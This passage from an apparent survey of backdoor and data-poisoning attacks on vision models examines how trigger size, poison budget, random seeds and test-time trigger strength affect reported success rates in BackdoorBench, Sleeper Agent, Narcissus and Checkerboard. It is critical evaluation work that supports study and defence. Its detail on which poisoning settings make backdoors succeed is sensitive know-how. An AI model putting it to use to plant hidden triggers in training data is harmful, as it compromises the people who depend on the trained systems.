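Even the 10.61% probably overstates the attack's success. When a trigger fails, the success rates that Lin and colleagues report are near 10% on the two datasets with ten classes, near 28% on CelebA and often below 1% on GTSRB, which has 43 classes. They describe the 10% as random guessing, but a model that ignores the trigger isn't guessing, since it still classifies most images correctly.

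The test would produce these floors if it mistakenly included images from the target class, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. CelebA's eight classes are uneven in size, so its floor can be higher than one in eight. If this is the cause, the earlier rescaling for guessing also works here. With a floor of 10%, a reported 55% becomes 50%, and 15% becomes about 6%. The same mistake might explain why Abad and colleagues report many failures at around 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but around 0% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

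### When a larger test patch fails

A more opaque test trigger nearly always worked at least as well as a fainter one, but increasing the trigger's size worked less reliably. On CelebA, models trained with an 8×8 bomb patch assigned 99.79% of images with that patch to the target class, but only 34.11% of images with a 24×24 version, which is close to the floor and means the attack had almost stopped working.

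Lin and colleagues explain that enlarging a picture also moves its parts. If the small and large versions overlap too little, the model no longer recognises the trigger. They checked this with other shapes. A ring, which looks quite different at each size in any one place, stopped working sooner as they enlarged it than a fan-shaped flower did. Raising the opacity leaves every part of the trigger where it was, which may be why it seldom causes this problem. (It isn't entirely safe either. One network, EfficientNet, dropped from 100% at opacity 0.4 to 62% at full opacity after training at 0.2.)

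Size is therefore an imperfect measure of a trigger's strength. Enlarging a picture can make it a different trigger to the model, so an attack that fails at a larger size may fail because the picture no longer matches the trigger the model learned, not because of the size itself.

### A plateau in driving policies

The next two results use the same patch size in training and testing, so a size mismatch can't explain them. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) attacked models that drive a car in a simple racing game and were trained to copy recorded actions (behavioural cloning). To make the car accelerate whenever a patch appeared, they used a clean-label attack, pasting the patch only on frames where the recorded driver was already accelerating.

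Kalra and colleagues poisoned 5% of the acceleration frames, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, and tried patches from one pixel to the full width of the 96×96-pixel frame. For each patch size, they trained five models from different random seeds. The attack's effect levelled off at around 5×5 pixels, which is 0.27% of the frame. They suggest that the network's early layers can already distinguish a patch of this size easily, so a larger patch doesn't make the attack more effective.

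The effect of the solid red patch may have levelled off simply because it had little room to grow. A 3×3 patch already made the models accelerate on 96% of frames, so a larger one could add at most four points. A patch of random grey and coloured noise gives stronger evidence of a plateau because it reached only 80% at 3×3, which left more room for improvement. Its effect also levelled off at a small patch size, and at a lower level than the red patch's. With 20% of the acceleration frames poisoned, both patches levelled off between 5×5 and 10×10.

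These percentages should also be compared with a baseline. Kalra and colleagues measure the "backdoor control rate", the share of triggered frames on which the model accelerates, but accelerating is often normal driving. Without a patch, the rate was 31% in one comparison and 22% in another. The red patch's 96% is therefore about 65 points above the 31% baseline.

Kalra and colleagues suggest that the share of poisoned actions may matter more than patch size, while Abad and colleagues concluded the opposite. Both can be right about their own experiments. Abad and colleagues used patches that mostly frozen victim models could barely learn, so a slightly larger patch made a big difference. The driving models could learn a tiny red square almost perfectly, and the tests of poison budget started from zero, where there is no backdoor.

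### A weaker effect at 60 pixels than at 50

Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, found an effect that rose and then fell. The models they attacked sort unlabelled images into groups by training a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image, such as two different crops. If both crops still contain the trigger, the network can learn to match them by the trigger instead of the object.

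The researchers poisoned 10% of the images in ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and tested three patch sizes. The scores are clustering accuracy in percent, so a larger drop means a stronger attack.

| Patch | Clean images | Triggered images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40×40 | 88.6 | 82.9 | 5.7 points |
| 50×50 | 88.4 | 73.3 | 15.1 points |
| 60×60 | 91.5 | 79.4 | 12.1 points |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that random cropping and resizing weaken the smallest patch, while the largest interferes with the image's content instead of serving as a compact shortcut. The evidence for a decline between 50×50 and 60×60 is weak. Zhou and colleagues report no error bars or number of repeats, and the drops differ by only 3 points, about as much as accuracy on clean images varies between the same models. Two other measures of clustering quality show a larger gap, so the decline may be real,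 but one comparison of three sizes can't establish it.

The drop in accuracy isn't an attack success rate either, because it includes any damage to the grouping, whether or not the images go to a group the attacker wanted. If a 60×60 patch only hid more of the object at test time, clustering would get worse and the attack would look stronger. Hiding the object can therefore explain a weaker attack only if it changed what the network learned in training.

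### Separating the effects of a larger patch

A larger patch can raise the success rate in several ways. The victim model may learn it more easily during training. At test time, the patch may give a stronger signal and hide more of the object, leaving less evidence for the true class. If the patch covers enough of the object, even a clean model makes mistakes.

A small inequality helps to keep these apart. Let *n* be the width of the patch in training and *m* its width at test time. Write *A* for the push the trigger gives towards the target class, and *E* for the visible evidence against that class. The attack succeeds on an image when

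$$A(n,m) > E(m)$$

Changing *n* alone doesn't affect *E*, because the test images stay the same, so any change in the success rate must come from what the model learned. Lin and colleagues' grid includes this experiment, with a 10×10 bomb patch on every CIFAR-10 test image. The success rate was 15% for a model trained with a 2×2 patch, 73% with 4×4 and 98% with 10×10. The test patch covered the same 9.8% of the image each time, so the rise can't be due to the patch covering more of the object. Part of the rise may come from a closer match between the training and test patches, and this comparison doesn't separate that effect from ease of learning.

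On a clean model, *A* is close to zero, so any extra errors come from the patch itself. When Zhou and colleagues tested a clean model on triggered images, clustering accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 89.0%. But they give a single result for all three patch sizes, so it doesn't show how much more harm the 60×60 patch does than the 40×40.

The bomb patch offers a rough substitute on CIFAR-10. The model trained with a 2×2 patch had hardly learned the backdoor, and its success rate at that size was 12.80%, near the floor. Enlarging the test patch to 10×10, nearly a tenth of the image, raised the rate only to 14.59%, so it moved fewer than 2% of images to the target class. The larger patch may have caused more errors than that, because the success rate doesn't count images misclassified into other classes.

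It's harder to tell whether covering the object helps a trigger that the model has learned, because enlarging the test patch changes both *A* and *E*. Abad and colleagues come close to testing this by varying the patch's position, since a patch in the middle usually covers more of the object than one of the same size in a corner. But they also moved the patch in training, and the middle position worked worse on two datasets and better on the third. A more direct test would keep a small working trigger in place and cover part of the object with a plain grey square. If the square raised the success rate much more than the same square did for a clean model, covering the object would be helping the trigger.

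In clean-label attacks, covering the object in training can also help the model learn the trigger. A patch that hides the object leaves the model with less other information from which to learn the label, much as the distortions used by Turner, Tsipras and Madry did. In the driving experiment, the largest patch covered the entire frame, so nothing else in a poisoned frame could predict acceleration.

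The patch-size tests of hidden-trigger attacks in the 2021 benchmark and *Sleeper Agent* don't separate these explanations. The patch never appears in the victim's training images, so *n* there means the size of the patch the attacker used when preparing the poison. The success rate rose when this size and the size of the test patch were changed together, so the results don't show which of the two was responsible.

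### Area share or pixel count

Patches on images of different sizes can be compared by pixel count or by share of the image area. The tests by Lin and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and CelebA allow a rough comparison, because CelebA images are four times as wide as CIFAR-10 images. These success rates are for the bomb patch, with the same patch size in training and testing.

| What the two patches share | CIFAR-10 patch | Success rate | CelebA patch | Success rate |
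|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39% of the image | 2×2 | 12.80% | 8×8 | 99.79% |
| 0.88% of the image | 3×3 | 13.40% | 12×12 | 99.96% |
| 64 pixels | 8×8 | 95.78% | 8×8 | 99.79% |
| 100 pixels | 10×10 | 97.78% | 10×10 | 99.84% |

Patches with the same number of pixels gave similar results, but results varied widely among patches that covered the same share of the image. A plausible reason is that a network's early layers process small blocks of pixels, and a picture of a bomb shrunk to four pixels has little left to recognise, however small the image around it is.

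But Lin and colleagues also poisoned about 16,000 images in CelebA and only 2,500 in CIFAR-10, and the datasets differ in other ways. The dataset alone can make this much difference. A 2×2 flower patch succeeded on 14% of images in CIFAR-10 and 85% in GTSRB, although both datasets have 32×32 images and both attacks used a 5% poisoning budget. The picture on the patch matters too. On CIFAR-10, a 2×2 Pokémon patch succeeded on 79% of images, while the 2×2 bomb patch failed.

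Abad and colleagues found the opposite. A corner patch 8% as wide as the image usually failed on TinyImageNet, where it was about 18 pixels wide, but often worked on CIFAR-10, where it was about 10 pixels wide. The larger patch did worse even though both covered 0.64% of the image, so neither pixel count nor share of the area explains the result. They also tested two attacks that make faint changes to the whole image. With a 2% budget, these reached success rates of at most 90% and 59%, against 99% for the patch.

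Neither a patch's pixel count nor its share of the image area reliably predicts success across these datasets. Pixel count seems the better guide to whether a network can learn the patch, and area share to how much of the object the patch hides. A proper test would use the same photographs at two resolutions, such as 64×64 and 128×128, with the same network and poison budget. If pixel count matters, an 8×8 patch should do about equally well at both resolutions, whereas if area share matters, an 8×8 patch on the small images should match a 16×16 patch on the large ones.

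## BackdoorBench: label-flipped attacks trained from scratch under one protocol

*BackdoorBench*, which Wu, Chen and colleagues introduced at NeurIPS in 2022, is a large collection of attacks and defences run under common settings. In its results, a plain white square with flipped labels, prepared without any surrogate model, works on 95% of test images against a network trained from scratch. By contrast, the success rate of Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack collapsed when victims trained from scratch, and Souri and colleagues needed a much more elaborate method to succeed there.

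### The protocol

Wu and colleagues ran each of eight attacks against nine defences and with no defence. They repeated this at five poison budgets, on four datasets and with five networks, which makes 8 × 10 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 8,000 evaluations.

| Setting | Choice in the 2022 edition |
|---|---|
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, TinyImageNet |
| Networks | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large, DenseNet-161 |
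| Poison budget | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set |
| Target | class 0, all-to-one |
| Patch for the BadNets attack | 3×3, white, lower right corner (larger on TinyImageNet) |
| Training | 50 to 200 passes through the data, depending on the dataset |
| Repeats | one run, random seed 0 |

The training is described only as "basic", but the *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* makes it fairly clear that the victim models started from random weights. It reports extra runs with different starting weights and names one additional network, a vision transformer, as the exception that started from an ImageNet checkpoint.

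Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) later enlarged *BackdoorBench* to 20 attacks, 32 defences and 11,492 attack-defence pairs. The code includes all 20 attacks and 32 defences, but the published evaluations cover only 12 attacks and 16 defences. One of the four networks in this edition is a vision transformer with 96.56% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, exactly the same as the fine-tuned vision transformer in the earlier supplement. This suggests that it was also fine-tuned, so its results probably don't belong with those of networks trained from scratch.

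Neither edition includes the hidden-trigger attack or Sleeper Agent. Wu and colleagues also left out methods that had too many settings or gave results that varied too much under the same settings. The benchmark's success rates therefore describe attacks that are relatively easy to reproduce.

### Success rates without a defence

These are the CIFAR-10 results for PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18. BadNets is Gu and colleagues' attack, with the white square instead of a yellow sticker. Blended lays a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image. SSBA hides a short string in the image, so the pattern differs from image to image. All three attacks are label-flipped.

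| Poison budget | Poisoned images | BadNets | Blended | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.23% | 56.11% | 1.62% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 50.06% | 93.30% | 35.67% |
| 1% | 500 | 74.73% | 94.88% | 73.44% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 88.74% | 99.62% | 94.91% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 95.03% | 99.92% | 97.86% |

With 500 poisoned images, each of these attacks succeeded on more than 73% of test images. When Souri and colleagues tested the hidden-trigger attack with the same number, its success rate was about 4%. Training from scratch therefore does not by itself make backdoor attacks fail.

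Sleeper Agent's success rate of 85.27% with 500 images is higher than BadNets' 74.73%, but this doesn't show that it is the stronger attack. Its patch has seven times the area of BadNets' patch, and each run has to fool the model on only one source class, while BadNets has to fool it on nine.

At the lowest budget, 0.1% of the training images, BadNets essentially failed on CIFAR-10. The model's clean accuracy was 93.61%, so its ordinary mistakes alone would put about 0.7% of images in the target class. But 0.1% of CIFAR-10 is only 50 images. On ImageNet it is nearly 1,300, and Wu and colleagues report a success rate of 75.86% for the same attack at that percentage.

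BackdoorBench also varied the width of the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10. The success rate rose from 64.61% with a single pixel to 97.87% with a 5×5 patch. Clean accuracy also rose, from 88.81% to 93.24%, although a stronger attack might be expected to lower it. A likely explanation is that when the patch is hard to detect, the model has to fit thousands of apparently ordinary pictures with wrong labels, which lowers its accuracy on clean images. A larger patch lets the model distinguish the mislabelled pictures from the rest.

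### Why a visible trigger works from scratch

The victim's own training does the attacker's work. Write ρ for the share of the training set that the attacker has poisoned. In a label-flipped attack, the average training loss is roughly

$$(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]+\rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(T(x)),\,t)\big]$$

The left term is the loss on ordinary images with their correct labels. The right term is the loss on triggered images with the target label, which the attacker wants to be small. Any training procedure that fits the data will reduce the right term, whatever the starting weights. The trigger then works on new images because the model generalises from the triggered examples, as it does from the ordinary ones.

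In a hidden-trigger attack, the training loss doesn't include the term the attacker wants to lower. The attacker has to change other images so that training on them lowers that term anyway. Souri and colleagues could solve this nested problem only approximately.

The visible trigger matters more than the flipped label. BackdoorBench includes two clean-label attacks that show the trigger during training. One is a version of the clean-label backdoor by Tsipras and colleagues, and the other, SIG, adds a wave pattern to the image. At a budget of 5%, which required poisoning half of the target class, the first succeeded on 99.50% of test images with PreAct-ResNet18 and SIG on 97.09%. The first reached only 43.06% on VGG-19.

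Wu and colleagues also found that, with 10% of the data poisoned, the loss on triggered images fell much faster during training than the loss on clean ones. All the poisoned images push the network towards the same label, so their effects on the weights add up, while clean images push it towards ten different labels. With only 0.1% or 0.5% of the data poisoned, the network often learned a poisoned image and then got it wrong again on the next pass, because there were too few poisoned images for the trigger to have a lasting influence.

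The two editions report different results for the BadNets patch. The 2022 supplement lists it among the quickly learned triggers, but in 2024 Wu and colleagues found that the network learned it more slowly than the clean images. They suggest that the patch is too small to survive data augmentation, but the 2022 paper says that training used no augmentation. Since augmentation can ruin a patch in one corner, anyone comparing BadNets scores from the two editions should check the augmentation setting in the code.

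An attack can fail even when the poisoned labels are flipped. On EfficientNet-B3, BadNets scored 9.51% with 10% of the training set poisoned, against 90% to 96% on the other four networks. EfficientNet-B3 had a clean accuracy of only 57.48% in this benchmark, so ordinary mistakes alone would produce a success rate of almost 5%. It did learn other triggers, with success rates of 87.76% for Blended and 99.71% for SIG. It also learned the BadNets patch when trained with DBD, a defence that first trains the network's features without labels, and the success rate rose to 94.26%.

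### Accuracy on triggered images

Besides clean accuracy and attack success rate, BackdoorBench reports what Wu and colleagues call robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. As in the Sleeper Agent results, triggered images counted in neither attack success rate nor robust accuracy went to other wrong classes.

The remainder matters most after a defence. The table below uses a budget of 10% of CIFAR-10 and a PreAct-ResNet18 network. Fine-tuning means further training on a small set of clean images. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes.

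| Attack and defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Triggered images classified correctly | Other wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, none | 91.32% | 95.03% | 4.67% | 0.30% |
| BadNets, fine-tuning | 89.96% | 1.48% | 89.39% | 9.13% |
| Clean-label backdoor, none | 84.59% | 99.92% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Clean-label backdoor, fine-tuning | 90.83% | 11.34% | 59.58% | 29.08% |
| Clean-label backdoor, fine-pruning | 89.53% | 0.44% | 13.32% | 86.24% |

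Fine-tuning repaired the BadNets model, which afterwards recognised triggered images about as well as clean ones. The model in the last row misclassifies almost 87% of triggered images, even though it scores better on the two usual measures, with a success rate of 0.44% and a clean accuracy close to 90%. The attacker can no longer choose the model's answer but can still make it wrong on most triggered images. The fine-tuned model in the row above recognised most of the same pictures, so the trigger itself doesn't hide the objects.

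A summary score can hide the damage completely. The 2024 edition of BackdoorBench rates defences by a "defense effectiveness rate", which Wu and colleagues took from earlier work, and by a "robust improvement rate" of their own:

$$\text{effectiveness}=\frac{1+\text{fall in success rate}-\text{fall in clean accuracy}}{2}$$

$$\text{improvement}=\frac{1+\text{rise in robust accuracy}-\text{fall in clean accuracy}}{2}$$

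Changes in the opposite direction count as zero, so a defence that does nothing scores 0.5 on both rates. The fine-tuned BadNets model scores 0.961 for effectiveness and 0.917 for improvement, and the fine-pruned clean-label model scores 0.997 and 0.566. The effectiveness rate therefore ranks the broken fine-pruned model above the repaired fine-tuned one, while the improvement rate shows that fine-pruning barely helped.

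Poisoning a large share of the training set can also lower clean accuracy, as it did for the undefended clean-label model. Ten percent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 5,000 images, the entire target class, so the model was trained on no unmarked images of that class. Its clean accuracy was about nine points below the 93.90% of a clean model, roughly the drop expected from failing on one class in ten. With half of the class poisoned, clean accuracy was 93.29%.

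Doubling the budget also made the clean-label backdoor easier to remove by fine-tuning, which a test without a defense would not show. After fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded on 96.34% of images when the budget was 5%, but on only 11.34% when it was 10%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the more heavily poisoned model fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning changes its weights more. A paper that reports only the success rate after fine-tuning, at a single budget, could therefore make the same attack look either highly resistant to the defense or easily removed by it.

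Two collapsed models show that Wu and colleagues left images of the target class out of the denominator for robust accuracy. On VGG-19, DBD produced some models that put every image in a single class, with a clean accuracy of exactly 10%. When that class was the target, as with BadNets, the success rate was 100%. When it was another class, as with SIG, the success rate was 0% and robust accuracy was 11.11%, or one in nine. If images of the target class had been included, robust accuracy would have been one in ten.

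A low success rate may also be deliberate, since Riaz and Yu question whether a high one is the attacker's only aim.

### Five seeds and three target classes

Fixing the random seed at 0 lets other researchers reproduce a result but hides any variation between runs, so Wu and colleagues repeated their tests of poison budget on CIFAR-10 with five seeds. The standard deviations were mostly small, and the exceptions came from two defences, Neural Cleanse and ABL. Neural Cleanse sharply lowers the success rate if it detects the backdoor but leaves it high otherwise, so the average of five runs may not be close to the result of any one run. ABL always sets aside 1% of the training images as suspects, and at low budgets its choice of images varied a great deal.

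In the 2024 edition, Wu and colleagues write that repeated attacks often show "large fluctuation", which they attribute to the random choice of which images to poison. Different ways of choosing the images gave clearly different success rates at a poisoning rate of 1% but similar ones at 10%. The choice probably matters less when the attack is already close to its maximum success rate.

In the more recent *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) studied how easy backdoors are to detect. They trained ResNet-18 models from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, using BackdoorBench's code for four attacks. Their main results come from one run per attack, with class 0 as the target. To check these results, they retrained models for each attack with four more seeds and with two other target classes.

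For BadNets, Blended and BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colours in an image, the success rate varied by less than 0.5 points across the five seeds. The fourth attack, WaNet, bends the image very slightly, and its success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. The main table gives only a single figure for WaNet, 98.5%, which doesn't show that the success rate could be more than 30 points lower with another seed.

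WaNet's results in BackdoorBench are hard to interpret for the same reason. On VGG-19, its attack success rate was 3.96% with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and 88.90% with 10%. This could mean that VGG-19 needs more than 5% to learn the trigger, or that seed 0 gave an unusually low result at 5%.

Changing the target class made a difference of less than one point for all four attacks, including WaNet.

A success rate that varies little between seeds can still differ greatly between laboratories. For BadNets at a budget of 5%, Tajalli and colleagues report 100% and BackdoorBench reports 88.74%. Tajalli and colleagues also report 100% at 0.3%, while BackdoorBench reports 50.06% at 0.5%. Patch size is an unlikely cause, because the average pixel change that Tajalli and colleagues measured is about what a white 3×3 square would produce. They used a slightly different network and trained it for twice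 as many passes through the data. Whatever the cause, the gap at 5% is more than twenty times the variation they found between seeds, so error bars from repeated seeds can greatly understate how much a success rate depends on the training recipe.

In BackdoorBench, poisoning more of the training data didn't always raise the attack success rate, even without a defence. Adap-Patch, an attack designed to weaken the link between trigger and target so that the poison is harder to detect, succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, but only 30.1% of the time at 5%. Each figure is from a single run, and on CIFAR-100 the attack did better at the higher poisoning rate.

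### Why this stability doesn't extend to class pairs

It would be easy to conclude from these tests that the choice of classes hardly matters. But an all-to-one success rate is already an average over nine class pairs. If *p*(*s*, *t*) is the success rate for source class *s* and target class *t*, then with ten classes of equal size the reported number is

$$A(t)=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{s\neq t}p(s,t)$$

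Averaging smooths out differences between pairs. If the nine rates varied independently, their average would vary a third as much as they do, so even a spread of about 28 points, like the one between Sleeper Agent's runs on random class pairs, would shrink to about 9. Changing the target from class 0 to class 1 also leaves eight of the nine source classes the same.

Another reason success rates near 100% hide differences is that no class pair can be difficult for such an attack. Blended succeeds on 99.62% of images from nine classes. Even if the remaining 0.38% all came from one class, the attack would still work on more than 96% of that class.

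Weaker attacks leave much more room for differences between source classes. BadNets at a budget of 1% fails on 25.27% of images, so the trigger could fail on every image of two of the nine source classes and still work on nearly every image of the other seven. The published average would be the same if the failures were spread evenly. Tajalli and colleagues tested seeds and target classes only at a budget of 5%, so their results are little evidence about weaker attacks, where Tsipras and colleagues did find large differences between target classes.

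Label-flipped attacks may also be less sensitive to the class pair than hidden-trigger attacks. BadNets adds the trigger to training pictures from every source class and gives them all the same label, so there is little in the training data to make the trigger work differently on one source class than on another. A hidden-trigger attack adds no such pictures to the training data.

Measuring how much the source class matters in BackdoorBench would require no new training. Wu and colleagues have published the poisoned models and their triggered test images, so anyone could sort each model's predictions by true class and report a success rate for each of the nine source classes instead of a single overall rate.

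## Checkerboard and the re-scoring of earlier clean-label attacks

In BackdoorBench, clean-label attacks with a visible trigger succeeded against models trained from scratch, but only when the attacker altered at least half of the target class. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 95.72% on CIFAR-10 with only 20 of 50,000 images poisoned. It also re-tests nine older clean-label attacks with the same number of poisoned images, and five succeeded less than 1% of the time.

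Two of those five are Sleeper Agent and Narcissus. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) designed Narcissus for an attacker who has training images of only the target class, such as a person who contributes photographs of their own face to a shared dataset. They report a success rate of 85.81% on TinyImageNet with 0.05% of the data poisoned, compared with 1.72% for existing clean-label attacks. Later papers report very different success rates for both attacks, and much of the disagreement comes from how the attacks were tested.

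### How Yang and colleagues tested Checkerboard

Checkerboard adds one fixed, faint pattern across each poisoned image. The main victim model is a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with data augmentation, and each score is an average over five runs. In the table below, CelebA-8 contains faces in eight classes, based on whether the person is wearing makeup, has an open mouth and is smiling. ImageNet-100 contains 100 of the ImageNet classes.

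| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA-8 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 20 | 50 | 20 | 520 |
| Share of the training set | 0.04% | 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.4% |
| Share of the target class | 0.4% | 10% | 0.04% | 40% |
| Perturbation bound | 10/255 | 10/255 | 10/255 | 16/255 |
| Success rate, target class 0 | 95.72% | 96.39% | 100% | 83.76% |
| Average over target classes | 93.04% (all 10) | 97.60% (10 of 100) | 100% (all 8) | 82.92% (10 of 100) |

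These are "native" success rates, which means that the trigger is as strong at test time as it was in training.

The ImageNet-100 result is sensitive to the number of poisoned images. With 460 instead of 520, the success rate was much lower, at 59.23%. On CIFAR-10 the attack needs far fewer, and a single poisoned image gave a success rate of 74.41%.

The success rate also depends on the victim's architecture. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, it ranged from 35.77% for a small vision transformer to 98.83% for DenseNet-121 when the models were trained from scratch. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned every weight of three networks pretrained on ImageNet, and the attack succeeded on 79% to 85% of ImageNet-100 images, about the same as for the ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The pretrained networks had different architectures from the ResNet-18, and their pretraining data already included the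 ImageNet-100 classes, so we can't conclude from the similar rates that pretraining makes no difference.

### What the averages over target classes cover

The CIFAR-10 average of 93.04% covers all 90 class pairs, because each class served as the target in turn and the trigger was added to test images from the other nine. Scores for individual targets ranged from 90.35% to 96.78%, so the 95.72% for class 0 is slightly high but not misleading. On ImageNet-100, only the first ten classes served as targets, so the average covers 990 of the 9,900 possible pairs. Scores for those targets ranged from 79.25% to 87.63%.

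Yang and colleagues calculated each score by averaging the success rates for every source class. They publish only the averages, which, as in BackdoorBench, could hide a source class that resists the trigger. The tables also have no error bars, although five runs per target would have been enough to estimate them.

The paper also reports results for clean models, which assigned 5.20% of CIFAR-10 images with the checkerboard trigger to class 0. Ordinary mistakes would account for about 0.65% if they were spread evenly across the classes, so the pattern by itself seems to push some images towards class 0. On CelebA-8, it seems to push images away from that class. Clean models misclassify about a fifth of ordinary faces but put only 0.01% of triggered faces in class 0. On both datasets, nearly all of the attack's success comes from the poisoning.

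### Triggers that cover the whole image

Patch area is not useful for comparing Checkerboard with Narcissus, since both usually cover the whole image. They vary in how much they change each pixel. A patch, by contrast, changes a few pixels by a large amount and leaves the rest unchanged.

There is no obvious single scale for comparing the size of full-image triggers and patches. At 10/255, a full-image trigger changes each of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image by 10, for a total of 10,240. An 8×8 patch has 64 pixels, so it would have to change each by 160 to reach the same total. If we add up the squared changes instead, which gives large changes more weight, the patch only has to change each pixel by 40 to match. A patch that changes each pixel by 100 is therefore smaller than the full-image trigger by the first measure and larger by the second.

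The perturbation bound also restricts different things in different attacks, so giving all three the same bound doesn't by itself make the comparison fair. In Checkerboard and Narcissus, the poisoned images contain the trigger, so a bound of 10/255 keeps it faint in training. In Sleeper Agent, the bound doesn't apply to the patch, which can be opaque.

This makes "native" hard to interpret for Sleeper Agent, which puts no trigger in the training data for the test trigger to match. Yang and colleagues still give it a native score and a score at 1.5 times the strength, but they don't describe the patch's size or opacity. If they faded the patch to 10/255 to match the other attacks, the trigger was much weaker than the original.

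### Making the trigger stronger at test time

As in the tests by Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker who has planted a faint trigger can use a stronger version later. Write δ for the pattern, with values between −1 and 1, α for its strength in training, and γ for the multiplier at test time. The test image is then

$$T_\gamma(x)=x+\gamma\,\alpha\,\delta$$

with any pixel values outside the valid range cut back to it. The native score uses γ = 1. Yang and colleagues cite Narcissus as the precedent for using a larger γ, and report most attacks at both 1 and 1.5.

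| Dataset | Narcissus, native | Narcissus, 1.5× | Checkerboard, native | Checkerboard, 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.53% | 0.97% | 95.72% | 99.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.42% | 25.48% | 96.39% | 99.48% |
| CelebA-8 | 8.29% | 9.04% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet-100 | 10.25% | 19.23% | 83.76% | 98.14% |

Strengthening the trigger at test time roughly doubled the success rate of Narcissus on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. It did little where the model had barely learned the trigger, and could do little where success was already near 100%. The largest gains came between these extremes. When Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with Checkerboard at only 4/255, the native success rate was 37.47%, and raising the test strength to 10/255 increased success to 95.92%.

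That last score, 95.92%, is practically the same as the 95.72% for models trained and tested at 10/255. The test images are altered equally in both cases, but the training images behind the 95.92% are altered much less. A paper that quoted 95.92% with "a bound of 4/255" would be quite misleading about the trigger, because that bound applies only to the training images.

It seems fair to strengthen the trigger at test time, because the attacker controls the test image and a victim who inspects the training set never sees it. But a stronger trigger is easier to notice and may be easier for an input filter to catch, so papers should report the strength used alongside any success rate with γ above 1. On CIFAR-10, the clean models' score was 5.18% at 1.5 times the native strength and 5.20% at the native strength, so the stronger pattern wasn't simply fooling every model.

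The trigger's strength at test time can also determine whether a defence appears to work. Yang and colleagues tried a filter that estimates the checkerboard pattern in each image and subtracts it. On CIFAR-10, the filter cut the success rate to 50.04% at native strength, but doubling the trigger's strength brought the rate back up to 89.19%. Strong blurring kept the standard trigger's success rate below 2% on CIFAR-10 at every strength tested.

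### Scores from later papers

Two other papers re-tested these attacks. Souri and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on guided diffusion, used a generative model to produce better starting images for poisoning and ran Sleeper Agent for comparison. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, studied small training sets that the victim enlarges with generated images. The table uses their scores from before the generated images are added. "Subset" means a training set with 100 images per class.

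| Attack | Tested by | Dataset | Trigger | Bound | Poisoned images | Classes | Training; runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agent | Souri and colleagues (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 8×8 patch | 16/255 | 25 (0.05%) | random pairs | scratch; 10 | 13.44% |
| Sleeper Agent | Souri and colleagues (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 8×8 patch | 16/255 | 50 (0.1%) | random pairs | scratch; 10 | 29.11% |
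| Sleeper Agent | Souri and colleagues (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 8×8 patch | 12/255 | 50 (0.1%) | random pairs | scratch; 10 | 13.58% |
| Sleeper Agent | Souri and colleagues (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 8×8 patch | 8/255 | 50 (0.1%) | random pairs | scratch; 10 | 6.91% |
| Sleeper Agent | Souri and colleagues (2024) | ImageNet | 30×30 patch | 16/255 | 100 (0.008%) | random pairs | scratch; 10 | 3.50% |
| Sleeper Agent | Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | not stated | 10/255 | 20 (0.04%) | class 1 to class 0 | scratch; 5 | 0.70% |
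| Sleeper Agent | Yang and colleagues | CelebA-8 | not stated | 10/255 | 20 (0.012%) | class 1 to class 0 | scratch; 5 | 36.10% |
| Sleeper Agent | Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | as published | as published | 500 (1%) | one source class | scratch; 5 | 61.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | Xiang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 subset | as published | as published | 20 (2%) | one source poisoned, all others scored | not stated | 10.41% |
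| Narcissus | Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | full image | 10/255 | 20 (0.04%) | all to class 0 | scratch; 5 | 0.53% |
| Narcissus | Yang and colleagues | CelebA-8 | full image | 10/255 | 20 (0.012%) | all to class 0 | scratch; 5 | 8.29% |
| Narcissus | Yang and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | full image | 16/255 | 520 (0.4%) | all to class 0 | scratch; 5 | 10.25% |
| Narcissus | Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | as published | as published | 500 (1%) | all to class 0 | scratch; 5 | 50.1% |
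| Narcissus | Xiang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 subset | full image, doubled at test | 8/255 | 20 (2%) | all to class 0 | not stated | 6.93% |
| Narcissus | Xiang and colleagues | CelebA subset | full image, doubled at test | 8/255 | 20 (2.5%) | all to class 0 | not stated | 73.20% |

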